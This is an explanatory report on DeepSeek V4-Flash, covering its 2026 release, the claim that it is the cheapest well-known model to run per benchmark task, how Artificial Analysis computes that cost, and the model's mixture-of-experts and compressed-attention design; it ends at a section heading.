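# DeepSeek V4-Flash and its rating as the cheapest well-known AI model to run (August 2026)

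## The release of V4-Flash and the claim made about it

DeepSeek V4-Flash is a large language model, a program that writes text and computer code in response to written requests. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April 2026 and the official version on 31 July. On 3 August, Reuters reported an estimate by Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco firm that tests AI models and compares their prices. The firm estimated that the model cost an average of three cents per test, by far the lowest among well-known models. AsiaOne reprinted the report as *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026). The release is often dated to August because the press coverage appeared then. For instance, the Chinese newspaper Global Times published Shen's *DeepSeek V4 Flash hailed as 'Ferrari at bicycle prices'* (2026) on 4 August.

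Suppliers of language models charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Artificial Analysis estimates on its page about the model, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*, that a million tokens fill about 1,500 A4 pages. Businesses can use a model in their own software through an API, a paid service that takes in text from another program and returns the model's output. The supplier bills them for the tokens they send and the tokens they receive. Some makers also publish a model's weights, or parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Anyone can download these open weights and run the model on their own machines.

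An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, running a command or a search, reading the result and continuing from there. Each step adds text to process, so agents use far more tokens than an ordinary chat does, and the people who run them care most about price. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. Artificial Analysis combines the results of nine benchmarks into one score out of 100, its Intelligence Index.

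### DeepSeek before V4

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, became known worldwide for R1, a model released on 20 January 2025 according to the company's change log, *更新日志* (2026). Within days its app topped the American download charts, which prompted Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek's AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S*. DeepSeek claimed to have needed only $6 million in computing power to develop R1, as Nover reported in *What DeepSeek means for the US-China AI war*, and technology shares fell around the world as investors asked why American companies were spending so much more. That argument was mostly about the cost of developing a model, whereas the August 2026 claim concerns only the cost of using one.

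Other Chinese startups (Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.AI) and the technology groups ByteDance and Alibaba soon drew attention away from DeepSeek. By the summer of 2026, the strongest model with open weights was Moonshot's Kimi K3. Alibaba presented its largest model so far, Qwen3.8-Max, on the day of the Reuters report. That report, as carried by AsiaOne, treated V4-Flash as an attempt to regain momentum with a very low price, which was what DeepSeek was best known for.

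Unnamed people told Bloomberg in July that DeepSeek was also preparing to sell shares to the public. They expected it to apply for a mainland Chinese listing before the end of the year and start trading in 2027 (now Finance, *DeepSeek據報已籌備A股IPO 最快今年申請上市*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had closed its first round of outside funding, worth $7 billion. In September it reportedly hired a bank for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO*, 2026). By late October it had raised a further $15 billion privately and the listing was still only a prospect, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). A company in that position wants to show investors that it is gaining customers and making a profit on what it sells them. A very low price helps it gain customers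 but may not leave a profit.

### From the preview to the official version

The preview of 24 April consisted of two models: V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion, of which it uses 13 billion for any one token. DeepSeek (2026) advertised both on cost from the start, as the beginning of an era of "affordable million-token context". Both models can take in up to a million tokens at once. Customers could use them through the API the same day. DeepSeek also published the weights, under what the programmer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek V4* (2026), called the standard MIT license, which permits commercial use.

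The official V4-Flash followed on 31 July, slightly later than a mid-July target and without the official V4-Pro that many had expected alongside it, as Caixin noted in *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies* (2026). V4-Pro came about two weeks later. The word "official" slightly overstates the release's status, since DeepSeek's own change log lists the API for this version as entering a public beta. DeepSeek labels the version V4-Flash-0731, after its date.

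On launch day, Artificial Analysis (2026) expected DeepSeek to publish the weights "in the coming weeks". DeepSeek put them online later that day, according to Agentpedia's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 Codex Responses API guide* (2026), and Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, described a download of 167 gigabytes and 304 billion parameters the same day. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the download includes an optional add-on that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check. Without the add-on, the model has 284 billion parameters, the same as in April.

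DeepSeek changed the post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves and solves tasks. It focused the new round on agent work but did not disclose how that round differed from the old one. The model's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 40 to 50, above the much larger V4-Pro preview's score of 44.

DeepSeek also added support for the Responses API, a format that OpenAI designed for exchanges between programs and models, and adapted the model to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. This is relevant to the price comparison because programmers who already used Codex could keep it and switch to DeepSeek's cheaper model by changing settings rather than rebuilding their product.

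The release did not change the model's architecture or size. It also left the models in DeepSeek's app and on its website unchanged, so anyone who opened the app on 3 August to try the world's cheapest well-known model was using a different one. Caixin wrote that the release further reduced API costs, but Artificial Analysis found the price per token unchanged from the preview, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis is the better authority here because it works from the price list, and DeepSeek's change log for 31 July doesn't mention a price cut either. The release gave customers a considerably better model at the prices they had been paying since April.

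DeepSeek replaced these prices with a new price list on 17 August, less than three weeks after the release. eWeek's *DeepSeek Opens V4-Flash API Public Beta With Major AI Agent Upgrade* had mentioned at the time of the release that DeepSeek planned to charge more at peak hours. A successor, V4.1-Flash, was on sale by 10 September, when Franzen (2026) described it in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. The rating therefore applies only to one version at its prices before 17 August.

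### What Reuters reported

Reuters reported four estimates by Artificial Analysis of the average cost of one test. The last column shows each estimate as a multiple of three cents.

| Model | Maker | Average cost per test | Multiple of V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | DeepSeek | $0.03 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $0.86 | about 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $1.86 | about 62 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $3.15 | about 105 |

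Reuters wrote that V4-Flash was "more than 100 times cheaper" than Claude Fable 5. Other coverage, such as *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the figure as 105. The published figures support only "around a hundred times", because V4-Flash's cost of three cents is rounded. The unrounded cost could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 cents, which would put the multiple between 126 and 90. Willison described the firm's chart as showing the model at roughly 2.8 cents, which would make the multiple about 112.

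A "test" here is a single task from the Intelligence Index. The Next Web's *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* mistook it for the whole index and said that three cents would put the model "through a full benchmark suite". Running the full index on V4-Flash cost $72.02, according to Artificial Analysis. The mistake does not affect the ranking, but a budget based on it would be too low by a factor of more than two thousand.

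The opening sentence of the Reuters story limits the claim with two qualifiers, and headlines tended to drop one or both. The first is that V4-Flash was the least expensive "among well-known models". Artificial Analysis had about 590 models in its database and showed 26 of them by default on its comparison charts. A small, obscure model that gives short answers could easily cost less per task without making the claim false.

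Even among well-known models, whether V4-Flash is the cheapest "by far" depends heavily on which rivals it is compared with. All three in the Reuters comparison are stronger and much more expensive. Reuters gave no cost for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's low-priced model, which scored 51 to V4-Flash's 50. OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80 percent on 30 July, and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* puts its cost after the cut at about five cents per task. V4-Flash was still cheaper, but only by a few cents. The hundredfold gap is with models at the top of the market, which can do things V4-Flash cannot.

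The other qualifier is "on benchmark tests". The three cents is an average over the tasks in the index, with the model running through DeepSeek's own API at its highest reasoning setting, where it writes out long deliberations before answering. Costs will differ for other work. One user whom Shen quoted reported spending $0.31 on a day of long, difficult tasks with V4-Flash, and $35 a week earlier on similar tasks with Kimi K3 and similarly priced models. The earlier bill was more than 110 times as high, whereas Kimi K3's benchmark average is 29 times that of V4-Flash. This is one person's tally of tasks that were only roughly alike, so it does not refute the average, but it shows how far a real bill can differ from it.

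### Three meanings of "cheap to run"

Reuters wrote that V4-Flash was cheap "to run", which can refer to at least three things: the price per token, the cost per task and the serving cost. Each can change without the others changing, and much of the confusion in the August coverage comes from switching between them.

The price per token is what a supplier charges, so it is easy to look up and check. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) compared DeepSeek's price of 28 cents with $25 for the same amount of output from Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, which is about 89 times as much. But the price varies by supplier, because the weights are open and other companies can sell access to V4-Flash at whatever price they like. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* lists it at $0.09 for input and $0.18 for output, about a third below DeepSeek's own price.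 However, DeepInfra charges more than six times DeepSeek's rate for input that the supplier has already processed and stored, which agents send in large quantities. Whether DeepSeek or DeepInfra is cheaper per token therefore depends on the customer's mix of tokens.

The three-cent figure is a cost per task, the weighted average that a customer pays for the model to attempt one task in the index. It depends on the number of tokens used as well as their price. Suppose one model charges $1 per million output tokens and needs 20,000 for a task, while another charges 25 cents per million and needs 100,000. The first costs 2 cents per task and the second 2.5 cents, although the second's price per token is a quarter as high. V4-Flash produced 210 million output tokens over the whole index, against a median of 62 million for the models that Artificial Analysis compares it with, but its price per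 token was low enough to offset the difference.

Cost per task is the more useful of the two measures for a buyer, and Reuters was right to prefer it. Mixing the two leads to claims that make no sense. For example, Shen quoted an entrepreneur who, in a single post about V4-Flash's chances against Claude, said the model was 100 times cheaper in token prices and then said it was 500 times cheaper. No figure in the Reuters report is close to 500 times.

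Serving cost is what the supplier itself spends on hardware, power and staff to run the model. This is perhaps the most natural reading of "cheap to run", but it is the one amount that Artificial Analysis did not measure. The firm calculates from price lists, so its three-cent figure would have been the same whether DeepSeek made a large profit on every task or lost money on it. A low price is some evidence of a low serving cost, since few companies can sell below cost indefinitely. But DeepSeek had just raised $7 billion and was competing for customers in a price war, and a company in that position might choose to sell at a loss for a while.

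华尔街见闻 relayed a report, from unnamed people, that DeepSeek's API business had annualized revenue of $400 million to $500 million and a gross margin above 50 percent. If that is right, the direct costs of the service were less than half of its revenue. The margin is for the API business as a whole, with no separate figure for V4-Flash.

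## How the cost of a benchmark task is measured

The cost of three cents per task that Reuters reported for V4-Flash is a weighted average over about nine thousand tasks. Some are single factual questions, and others are office assignments on which a model may work for up to 250 turns. Artificial Analysis calculates the average and gives half of the weight to agent work. If every task counted equally, the average would be less than one cent.

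### The nine evaluations

Artificial Analysis tests both AI models and the services that sell access to them. It also offers clients its data and custom analysis, according to its *API & Data Access Services*. The firm has some ties to the industry it rates. It helped Anthropic evaluate Claude Fable 5 before its release, and later did the same for OpenAI with GPT-5.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). DeepLearning.AI disclosed in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* that its founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in the firm. These ties call for some caution, but none gives the firm an obvious motive to make a Chinese competitor look cheap.

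Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index on 16 June, and that version was current when Reuters published its report. The weights below come from the announcement, and the task counts come from the index's published methodology.

| Evaluation | What one task asks for | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Documents or other files for a professional assignment | 220 | 20% |
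| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | A finished job on a computer's command line | 89 | 16% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Help for a bank customer, using policy documents and account tools | 97 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | An answer to a very hard academic question | 2,158 | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | An answer to a factual question, or an admission of not knowing | 6,000 | 12% |
| SciCode | Python code for a scientific problem | – | 8% |
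| GPQA Diamond | A choice among four answers to a science question | 198 | 6% |
| AA-LCR | An answer drawn from about 100,000 tokens of documents | 100 | 6% |
| CritPt | A solution to a research-level physics problem | 70 | 6% |

Tasks vary greatly in the amount of work they involve. In AA-Omniscience, a model receives one question, on a subject such as law or software engineering, and answers it once. The customer pays for the tokens in the short question, any reasoning the model writes out, and the answer.

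A GDPval-AA task is an assignment from one of 44 occupations, often with reference files. The model works in an isolated computer environment where it can run commands, search the web and open pages, then submits its work as files. Other language models compare these files with a competing model's. At each turn, the model processes the earlier turns again, so one assignment can use many times as many tokens as a factual question.

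The three agent evaluations, listed first in the table, together contain only 406 tasks but make up 50 percent of the weight, while the 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience make up 12 percent.

### The formula

To calculate the average, Artificial Analysis adds up what a model's tokens cost in one evaluation, with each kind of token at its own price. It divides the sum by the number of tasks in that evaluation and multiplies the result by the evaluation's weight. Adding the nine results gives the cost per task:

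cost per task = Σᵢ wᵢ × (Σₖ pₖ × tᵢₖ) ÷ nᵢ

Here *i* stands for one of the nine evaluations, *wᵢ* for its weight and *nᵢ* for its number of tasks. The letter *k* stands for a kind of token, *pₖ* for the price of one such token, and *tᵢₖ* for how many of them the model used in evaluation *i*. There are five kinds:

- new input, which the supplier has to process from scratch
- cache hits, input that the supplier has already processed and stored
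- cache writes, input that the supplier puts into storage, for which some suppliers charge extra
- reasoning, the deliberation that the model writes before it answers
- the answer itself

AA-LCR is a convenient example because the size of its input is known. Suppose that, to answer one question, V4-Flash reads 100,000 tokens of documents, none of them cached, and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The input costs 1.4 cents at $0.14 per million tokens and the output costs 0.28 cents at $0.28 per million, for a total of 1.68 cents. If that were typical, AA-LCR, with its weight of 6 percent, would add 0.1 cents to the overall average.

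The formula has no term for success, so a model that gives up early or gets everything wrong can have a very low cost per task.

Artificial Analysis has described this average in two inconsistent ways. In its June announcement, it said that it divides the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks, and did not mention weights. The definitions on its model pages and in its general methodology include the weights.

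V4-Flash's three-cent figure must be the weighted average, because dividing the total cost by the number of tasks gives a much lower result. The whole index cost $72.02, and the eight evaluations other than SciCode contain 8,932 tasks, which works out to 0.8 cents per task. Counting the SciCode tasks would lower that further.

An example with invented costs shows how the averages can differ so much. If V4-Flash spent 5 cents on each of the 406 agent tasks and 0.6 cents on each of the other 8,526, the total would be about $71.50, close to the real total. The plain average would be 0.8 cents. If each group counted for half, however, the average would be 2.8 cents, with 2.5 cents of that coming from the agent tasks. The real costs certainly vary more within each group. But a reader who takes "three cents per test" as the price of a typical question is probably overestimating it several times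 over, and underestimating the price of a long agent task.

### What the $72 paid for

V4-Flash's 210 million output tokens cost $58.80 at $0.28 per million, or 82 percent of the $72.02 total. The remaining $13 or so paid for input tokens, most of them presumably at the much lower price for cache hits.

This split is correct only if the cost and the token count cover the same runs. Artificial Analysis repeats some evaluations to reduce the effect of luck. Under its methodology, for example, a model attempts each Terminal-Bench task three times and each banking task five times. The firm says the total cost excludes these repeats, so $72.02 is the cost of running the index once. It is less clear whether the count of 210 million tokens also excludes them. If the count includes them, output accounted for less than $59 of the bill and input for more than $13.

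On launch day, Artificial Analysis gave a slightly lower count of about 206 million tokens for the official version, 12 percent below the preview's 234 million. Prices were unchanged, so the drop would have cut the output cost by about $8. The official version was better than the preview and also slightly cheaper to use.

Output probably makes up a smaller part of the three cents than of the $72, because the weighted average gives more weight to agent tasks, in which a model reads a great deal. Output's share can be calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used 15,000 output tokens per task in early July, at $30 per million, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). Output therefore accounted for 45 cents of its $1.04 cost per task, and the rest, more than half, was for input of one kind or another.

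### Why the price per token is not enough

V4-Flash produced 3.4 times as many output tokens as the median for the 162 similarly priced models that Artificial Analysis compares it with. That median was 62 million tokens.

The median output price in the class was $0.88 per million tokens, about three times V4-Flash's price. But V4-Flash produced so much more output than the median that its output bill was $59, slightly more than the roughly $55 that a model with the median price and the median output would have cost.

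No single model necessarily has both median values. The comparison is also unfair to V4-Flash, which scored 50 on the index when the median for the class was 17. Many of those models may generate less text because they attempt less. The comparison still shows that V4-Flash's low price per token did not by itself guarantee a low total cost.

Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens at its launch, 179 times as much as V4-Flash. Because users also pay for input tokens, Artificial Analysis publishes a blended price as well, which assumes seven cached input tokens and two new ones for every output token. At that blended price, a million tokens cost about 5.8 cents on V4-Flash and $7.70 on Fable 5, or 133 times as much. Per task, Fable 5 cost 105 times as much as V4-Flash.

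For GPT-5.6 Sol at its July prices, the same three ratios are 107, 75 and 62. In both cases, V4-Flash's advantage was smaller in the tests than the list prices suggest. V4-Flash's long output is a likely reason, although the tasks may also have needed a different mix of tokens than the recipe assumes.

Each maker has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the same page can come to more tokens on one model than on another. Suppliers charge by their own model's token count. Cost per task accounts for this difference because it multiplies each supplier's prices by the number of tokens that supplier would bill.

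### The ratios and their margin of error

The multiples in the press were calculated by dividing by three cents, which is a rounded number, so each multiple has a range. The table shows these ranges, along with the multiples based on the costs Artificial Analysis published on 17 July in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

| Model | Cost on 3 August | Multiple of 3 cents | Range for 2.5 to 3.5 cents | Cost on 17 July | Multiple of 3 cents |
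|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $0.86 | 29 | 25–34 | $0.94 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.86 | 62 | 53–74 | $1.04 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $3.15 | 105 | 90–126 | $2.75 | 92 |

At the July costs of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, V4-Flash is cheaper by the same multiples, within rounding. But GPT-5.6 Sol's cost rose by 79 percent in a little over two weeks, and at its July cost V4-Flash would have been 35 times cheaper instead of 62. Fable 5's cost had also changed earlier, falling from $3.25 in June to $2.75 in July.

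A higher price per token does not seem to be the cause. Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in early July, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* now lists prices of $4 and $20.

The way Artificial Analysis treats cached input may explain this. It calculates costs from a model's token counts and live measurements of how much of the model's input is typically cached, rather than how much was cached during the test. A model's cost per task can therefore change even if the model, its prices and its test results stay the same. For Sol, cached input cost a tenth as much as new input. If the cached share had fallen from, say, 95 percent to 73 percent, that alone would have raised the cost per task from $1.04 to about $1.86.

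Apart from a price cut, the cost of GPT-5.6 Luna seems to have grown by a factor similar to Sol's. Luna cost 21 cents per task in early July, so OpenAI's 80 percent price cut at the end of the month should have brought it down to about 4 cents. But Artificial Analysis put V4-Flash about 60 percent below Luna after the cut, which implies 7 cents or a little more for Luna. DeepLearning.AI's figure of five cents lies between the two. A change in how Artificial Analysis measures OpenAI's models generally could explain the growth in both models' costs. This is an inference from a few rounded numbers, but it makes the 60-fold ratio the least dependable of the three. The ratio of about a hundred to Claude Fable 5 held up better.

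### Cheaper models that are less well known

The claim would very likely have been false without the words "well-known". In late July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed two models at $0.00 per million tokens: Devstral 2, from the French company Mistral, and North Mini Code, from the Canadian company Cohere. Under the formula, a model with free tokens costs nothing per task. V4-Flash could have been the cheapest model in the firm's database only if both companies had begun to charge within about a week.

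At least one of these rivals, North Mini Code, is much weaker. It is a small programming model that scored 27.6 in June, under the previous version of the index.

Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 came next on the list of lowest prices. The term "well-known" is harder to apply to them, because Google is better known than DeepSeek even if these models are not. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne did not define the term.

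Artificial Analysis also ranks V4-Flash first on price among the 162 models in its class. The class only includes models that cost between $0.15 and $1 per million tokens, weighted at three input tokens to one output token. V4-Flash costs $0.175 by this measure, close to the lower limit. Any model below $0.15 belongs to another class, so the ranking gives little independent support to the claim that V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known model to run.

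In June, Artificial Analysis measured the preview of V4-Pro, DeepSeek's own larger model, at four cents per task, which weakens the claim that V4-Flash is the cheapest "by far".

### What the three cents depends on

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model deliberates, has a large effect on cost. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported that the amount of output Claude Opus 5 produced on the GDPval-AA tasks varied about eightfold between the lowest and highest settings. At the two settings below the maximum, Opus 5 could outperform the older Opus 4.8 for less money per task.

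The figures for V4-Flash and its rivals are for maximum effort where a model offers that setting. Many customers will use a lower one. OpenAI, for instance, sets GPT-5.6 Sol to medium effort by default. Every model with lower settings would cost less to run at them, but the cost ratios between models could rise or fall, because some models would save more than others.

The measured cost also depends on the supplier. Artificial Analysis uses either the price on the model maker's own API or the median price across all suppliers. For V4-Flash it used DeepSeek's API, where cache hits cost 98 percent less than new input. The firm called this discount a key reason for the cost gap with Luna, since most of the industry gives 90 percent. The three-cent figure therefore applies only to DeepSeek's own service.

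The choice of tasks and weights is partly a matter of judgment. Version 4.1 raised the share of its "Agents" category (GDPval-AA and the banking tasks) from 25 to 34 percent. It also raised the limit on a GDPval-AA task from 100 turns to 250, so a single task can cost more. Both changes make sense if the aim is to reflect how businesses increasingly use these models, but they make the average less relevant to someone who mostly asks short questions. The tests are also mainly in English and mostly text, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of other work, such as work in Chinese, where the same content may take a different number of tokens.

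Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.1 of its index with version 4.1.1 on 6 August, three days after the Reuters report. The new version used a newer set of banking tasks and new grading models. Artificial Analysis then replaced most of the evaluations during the autumn. Costs per task from different versions are not directly comparable, even for the same model at the same prices.

The cost listed for Claude Fable 5, the most expensive entry in the comparison, includes work by a second model. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a message as potentially harmful, the system can pass it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback in about 8 percent of tasks in its June tests, mostly on scientific questions. Anthropic's figure for ordinary use was below 5 percent of sessions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several organizations reported that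 they could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and the fallback rate in one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100 percent.

The fallback has little effect on the cost comparison. Opus 4.8 costs half as much per token as Fable 5. If the rerouted tasks were of average cost and weight, and Fable 5 would have used as many tokens on them, Fable 5's cost without the fallback would have been about $3.28 instead of $3.15. Its ratio to V4-Flash would then rise from 105 to 109. The real difference is probably smaller, because the science questions that trigger the fallback tend to be short and carry little weight. Running all of Humanity's Last Exam on Fable 5 cost about $2,200, including the fallback, or roughly a dollar per question. The exam has a weight of 12 percent, so it adds only about 12 cents to Fable 5's average.

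## How the model does less computation per token

DeepSeek charges 28 cents for a million output tokens, and it can make a profit at that price only if its hardware spends very little time on each token. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains how the company designed its V4 models to keep that time short. The report covers the preview versions, but the official V4-Flash has the same architecture.

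Most of the saving comes from using less than a twentieth of the model's parameters for each token and keeping only a compressed record of earlier text. DeepSeek also stores most of the parameters in a very compact number format and wrote its software so that the chips spend less time idle.

### Mixture of experts

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. V4-Flash has 43 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier text, and a feed-forward step then transforms the token's own numbers. In a conventional model, the feed-forward step uses all of its parameters for every token.

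V4-Flash uses a mixture of experts. In every layer, the feed-forward step consists of 257 small networks, called experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token. For each token, a router scores the other 256 and sends the token only to the six with the highest scores. In the first three layers, a fixed rule replaces the router and picks the six experts based on the token's identity.

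According to the published dimensions, each expert has three tables of 4,096 by 2,048 numbers, or about 25 million parameters. The experts in all 43 layers have about 278 billion parameters in total, nearly the whole model. But each token goes through only seven experts per layer, which have about 7.6 billion parameters across all the layers. Attention and the other parts that every token uses bring the number of active parameters to 13 billion, out of 284 billion.

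Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so V4-Flash does about 1/22 of the computation of a conventional model with 284 billion parameters. A conventional model of that size would probably be more capable, so DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, is a fairer comparison. V3.2 is also a mixture of experts and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters, but in DeepSeek's own tests it beat V3.2 on most benchmarks before either model had gone through post-training.

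A mixture of experts saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts and the supplier has to keep all of them loaded. With a single user, most of them would be unused at any moment. A supplier with many customers can process their tokens together, and in a batch of 256 tokens each of the 256 routed experts receives six tokens on average. A company with DeepSeek's traffic can therefore use the design far more efficiently than someone who runs the downloaded model alone.

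### Why long texts are expensive

In the attention step, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the key of every earlier token and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average the values. If the new token is "it", for example, the noun that "it" refers to may get a large weight.

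In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier token, so the thousandth token requires 999 comparisons and the millionth requires 999,999. The work for the whole text therefore grows with the square of its length. An agent that has been running for hours may have accumulated hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the model compares each new token with all of them in every layer.

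The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so suppliers store them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache takes up memory on the same chips that hold the model's weights, and it grows with every token. Suppliers can also copy it to disk and reuse it for later requests, which is why they can charge less for cache hits.

A chip with less free memory can process fewer requests at once. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, gives limited space for the KV cache as one reason DeepSeek's chips often process fewer requests at a time than their computing power allows. A smaller cache therefore lowers the cost of each token even if the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

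### Compressed Sparse Attention

From the third layer on, V4-Flash alternates between two kinds of attention. The more detailed kind is Compressed Sparse Attention, or CSA. If CSA comes first, 21 of the model's 43 layers use it.

CSA first merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one. The merged entry is a weighted average, and the model calculates the weights from the text itself:

Eᵢ = Σⱼ sⱼ × cⱼ, where sⱼ = exp(zⱼ + bⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(zₖ + bₖ)

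Here *Eᵢ*, a list of 512 numbers, is the merged entry for the *i*-th group of four tokens. Both *j* and *k* run over eight tokens, the four in the group and the four in the group before it. For token *j*, *cⱼ* is the uncompressed entry, *zⱼ* is a score the model computes, and *bⱼ* is a learned adjustment for the token's place among the eight. The division makes the eight weights *sⱼ* add up to 1.

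Suppose seven of the eight tokens have the same score and the other, perhaps a name or a number, scores 2 points higher. That token then gets a weight of 51 percent, and the others get 7 percent each. The model sets the weights separately for each of the 512 numbers, so different tokens can have the most weight in different parts of the same entry.

Each token contributes to two merged entries, its own group's and the next group's, and the model computes a separate *c* and *z* for each. Because of this overlap, a phrase that straddles two groups still ends up together in one entry. There is only one entry for every four tokens, so the stored text is a quarter as long.

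A text of a million tokens still has 250,000 merged entries. To avoid reading them all, CSA has an indexer, a small component that estimates how relevant each entry is to the current token:

I(t, s) = Σₕ wₜₕ × max(0, qₜₕ · kₛ)

*I(t, s)* is the score of entry *s* for token *t*. The indexer has 64 "heads", numbered by *h*, which make separate comparisons. For each head, *qₜₕ* is a query of 128 numbers computed from the current token, and *kₛ* is a key of 128 numbers stored with the entry. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The formula then replaces negative results with zero, multiplies each head's result by a weight *wₜₕ*, also computed from the current token, and adds up the 64 weighted results.

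The model then reads only the 512 entries with the highest scores. A text of up to 2,048 tokens has at most 512 entries, so the model reads them all. At a million tokens, it reads about one entry in 500.

If the indexer scores a relevant entry too low, that layer cannot use the entry for the current token. DeepSeek trained the model to work with this restriction. It used ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens, switched to sparse attention when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens, and kept using that for the rest of training.

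DeepSeek reports that storing the index scores in 16 bits instead of 32 made the selection twice as fast and still picked 99.7 percent of the same entries. That figure shows that the rounding did little harm, but it doesn't show whether the selected entries were the right ones. Scores on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, are more relevant. Before post-training, V4-Flash scored 44.7 and V3.2 scored 40.2. DeepSeek had also trained V4 on more long documents, so the new attention method may not explain the higher score, but it evidently did not ruin the model's ability to use long texts.

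### Heavily Compressed Attention and the sliding window

The other 20 layers use Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA), which merges every 128 tokens into one entry with the same kind of weighted average, but without overlap between groups. This shrinks a million tokens to about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to read all of them for each new token, so HCA needs no indexer.

HCA gives the model a coarse view of the whole text, while CSA gives it a closer view of selected passages. The two kinds of layer alternate, so information that a CSA layer misses may still reach the model, in less detail, through the next HCA layer.

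Both methods can leave out the tokens just before the current one. The model can use a merged entry only when every token in its group is in the past, since otherwise the entry would contain information about tokens the model has yet to write. *DeepSeek V4 in vLLM*, by the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, notes that the model would have no HCA entry to read for a token near the beginning of a text. The most recent words are also usually the most important for choosing the next one.

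DeepSeek therefore gave every layer a sliding window that keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed. The first two layers have only this window. In a CSA layer, a token reads at most 512 merged entries and 128 from the window, or 640 in total, however long the text is.

### The memory needed for a million tokens

The size of V4-Flash's KV cache follows from these dimensions and the number formats. Each entry has 512 numbers. DeepSeek stores 64 of them, which carry information about position, in 16 bits each, and the other 448 in 8 bits each. An entry therefore takes 128 + 448 = 576 bytes. The indexer's keys have 128 numbers of 4 bits each, or 64 bytes. For one text of a million tokens, this gives:

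| Part of the cache | Layers | Entries per layer | Bytes per entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA entries | 21 | 250,000 | 576 | 3.02 GB |
| CSA indexer keys | 21 | 250,000 | 64 | 0.34 GB |
| HCA entries | 20 | 7,812 | 576 | 0.09 GB |
| Sliding windows | 43 | 128 | 576 | 0.003 GB |

The total is about 3.5 GB, excluding some small extras such as the scale factors that low-precision formats need. The CSA layers use nearly all of this memory.

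The technical report compares the cache with that of a common design, grouped-query attention with eight groups. That design stores eight keys and eight values for each token in every layer. Each key or value consists of 128 16-bit numbers, so a token takes up 4,096 bytes per layer. With 43 layers and a million tokens, the cache would take up about 176 GB. V4-Flash needs 2 percent of that, which matches DeepSeek's figure of "approximately 2%" for the V4 models.

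In this calculation, the fiftyfold saving comes from sharing numbers, merging tokens and lowering precision. V4-Flash uses the same 512 numbers as both key and value, and all of its attention heads share them, whereas the common design stores 2,048 numbers per token. This alone would reduce 176 GB to 44 GB. Merging tokens reduces it further to 5.5 GB. The indexer's keys would add 1.3 GB at 16 bits, and the lower precision then halves the total.

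A server with 400 GB of memory left after loading a model's weights could hold the caches of two texts of a million tokens each with the common design, and 115 with V4-Flash's design.

vLLM did a similar calculation for a V4 model with 61 layers, the size of V4-Pro. With everything in 16 bits, its cache would take up 9.62 GiB at this length (a GiB is about 7 percent more than a GB), compared with 83.9 GiB for a model built like V3.2. Lower precision would roughly halve the V4 figure. This is an outside check of DeepSeek's arithmetic, though it starts from the same published design and is not a measurement of a running server. The successor to V4-Flash compresses the cache further still, as the title of its own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), advertises.

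### How the computation grows with length

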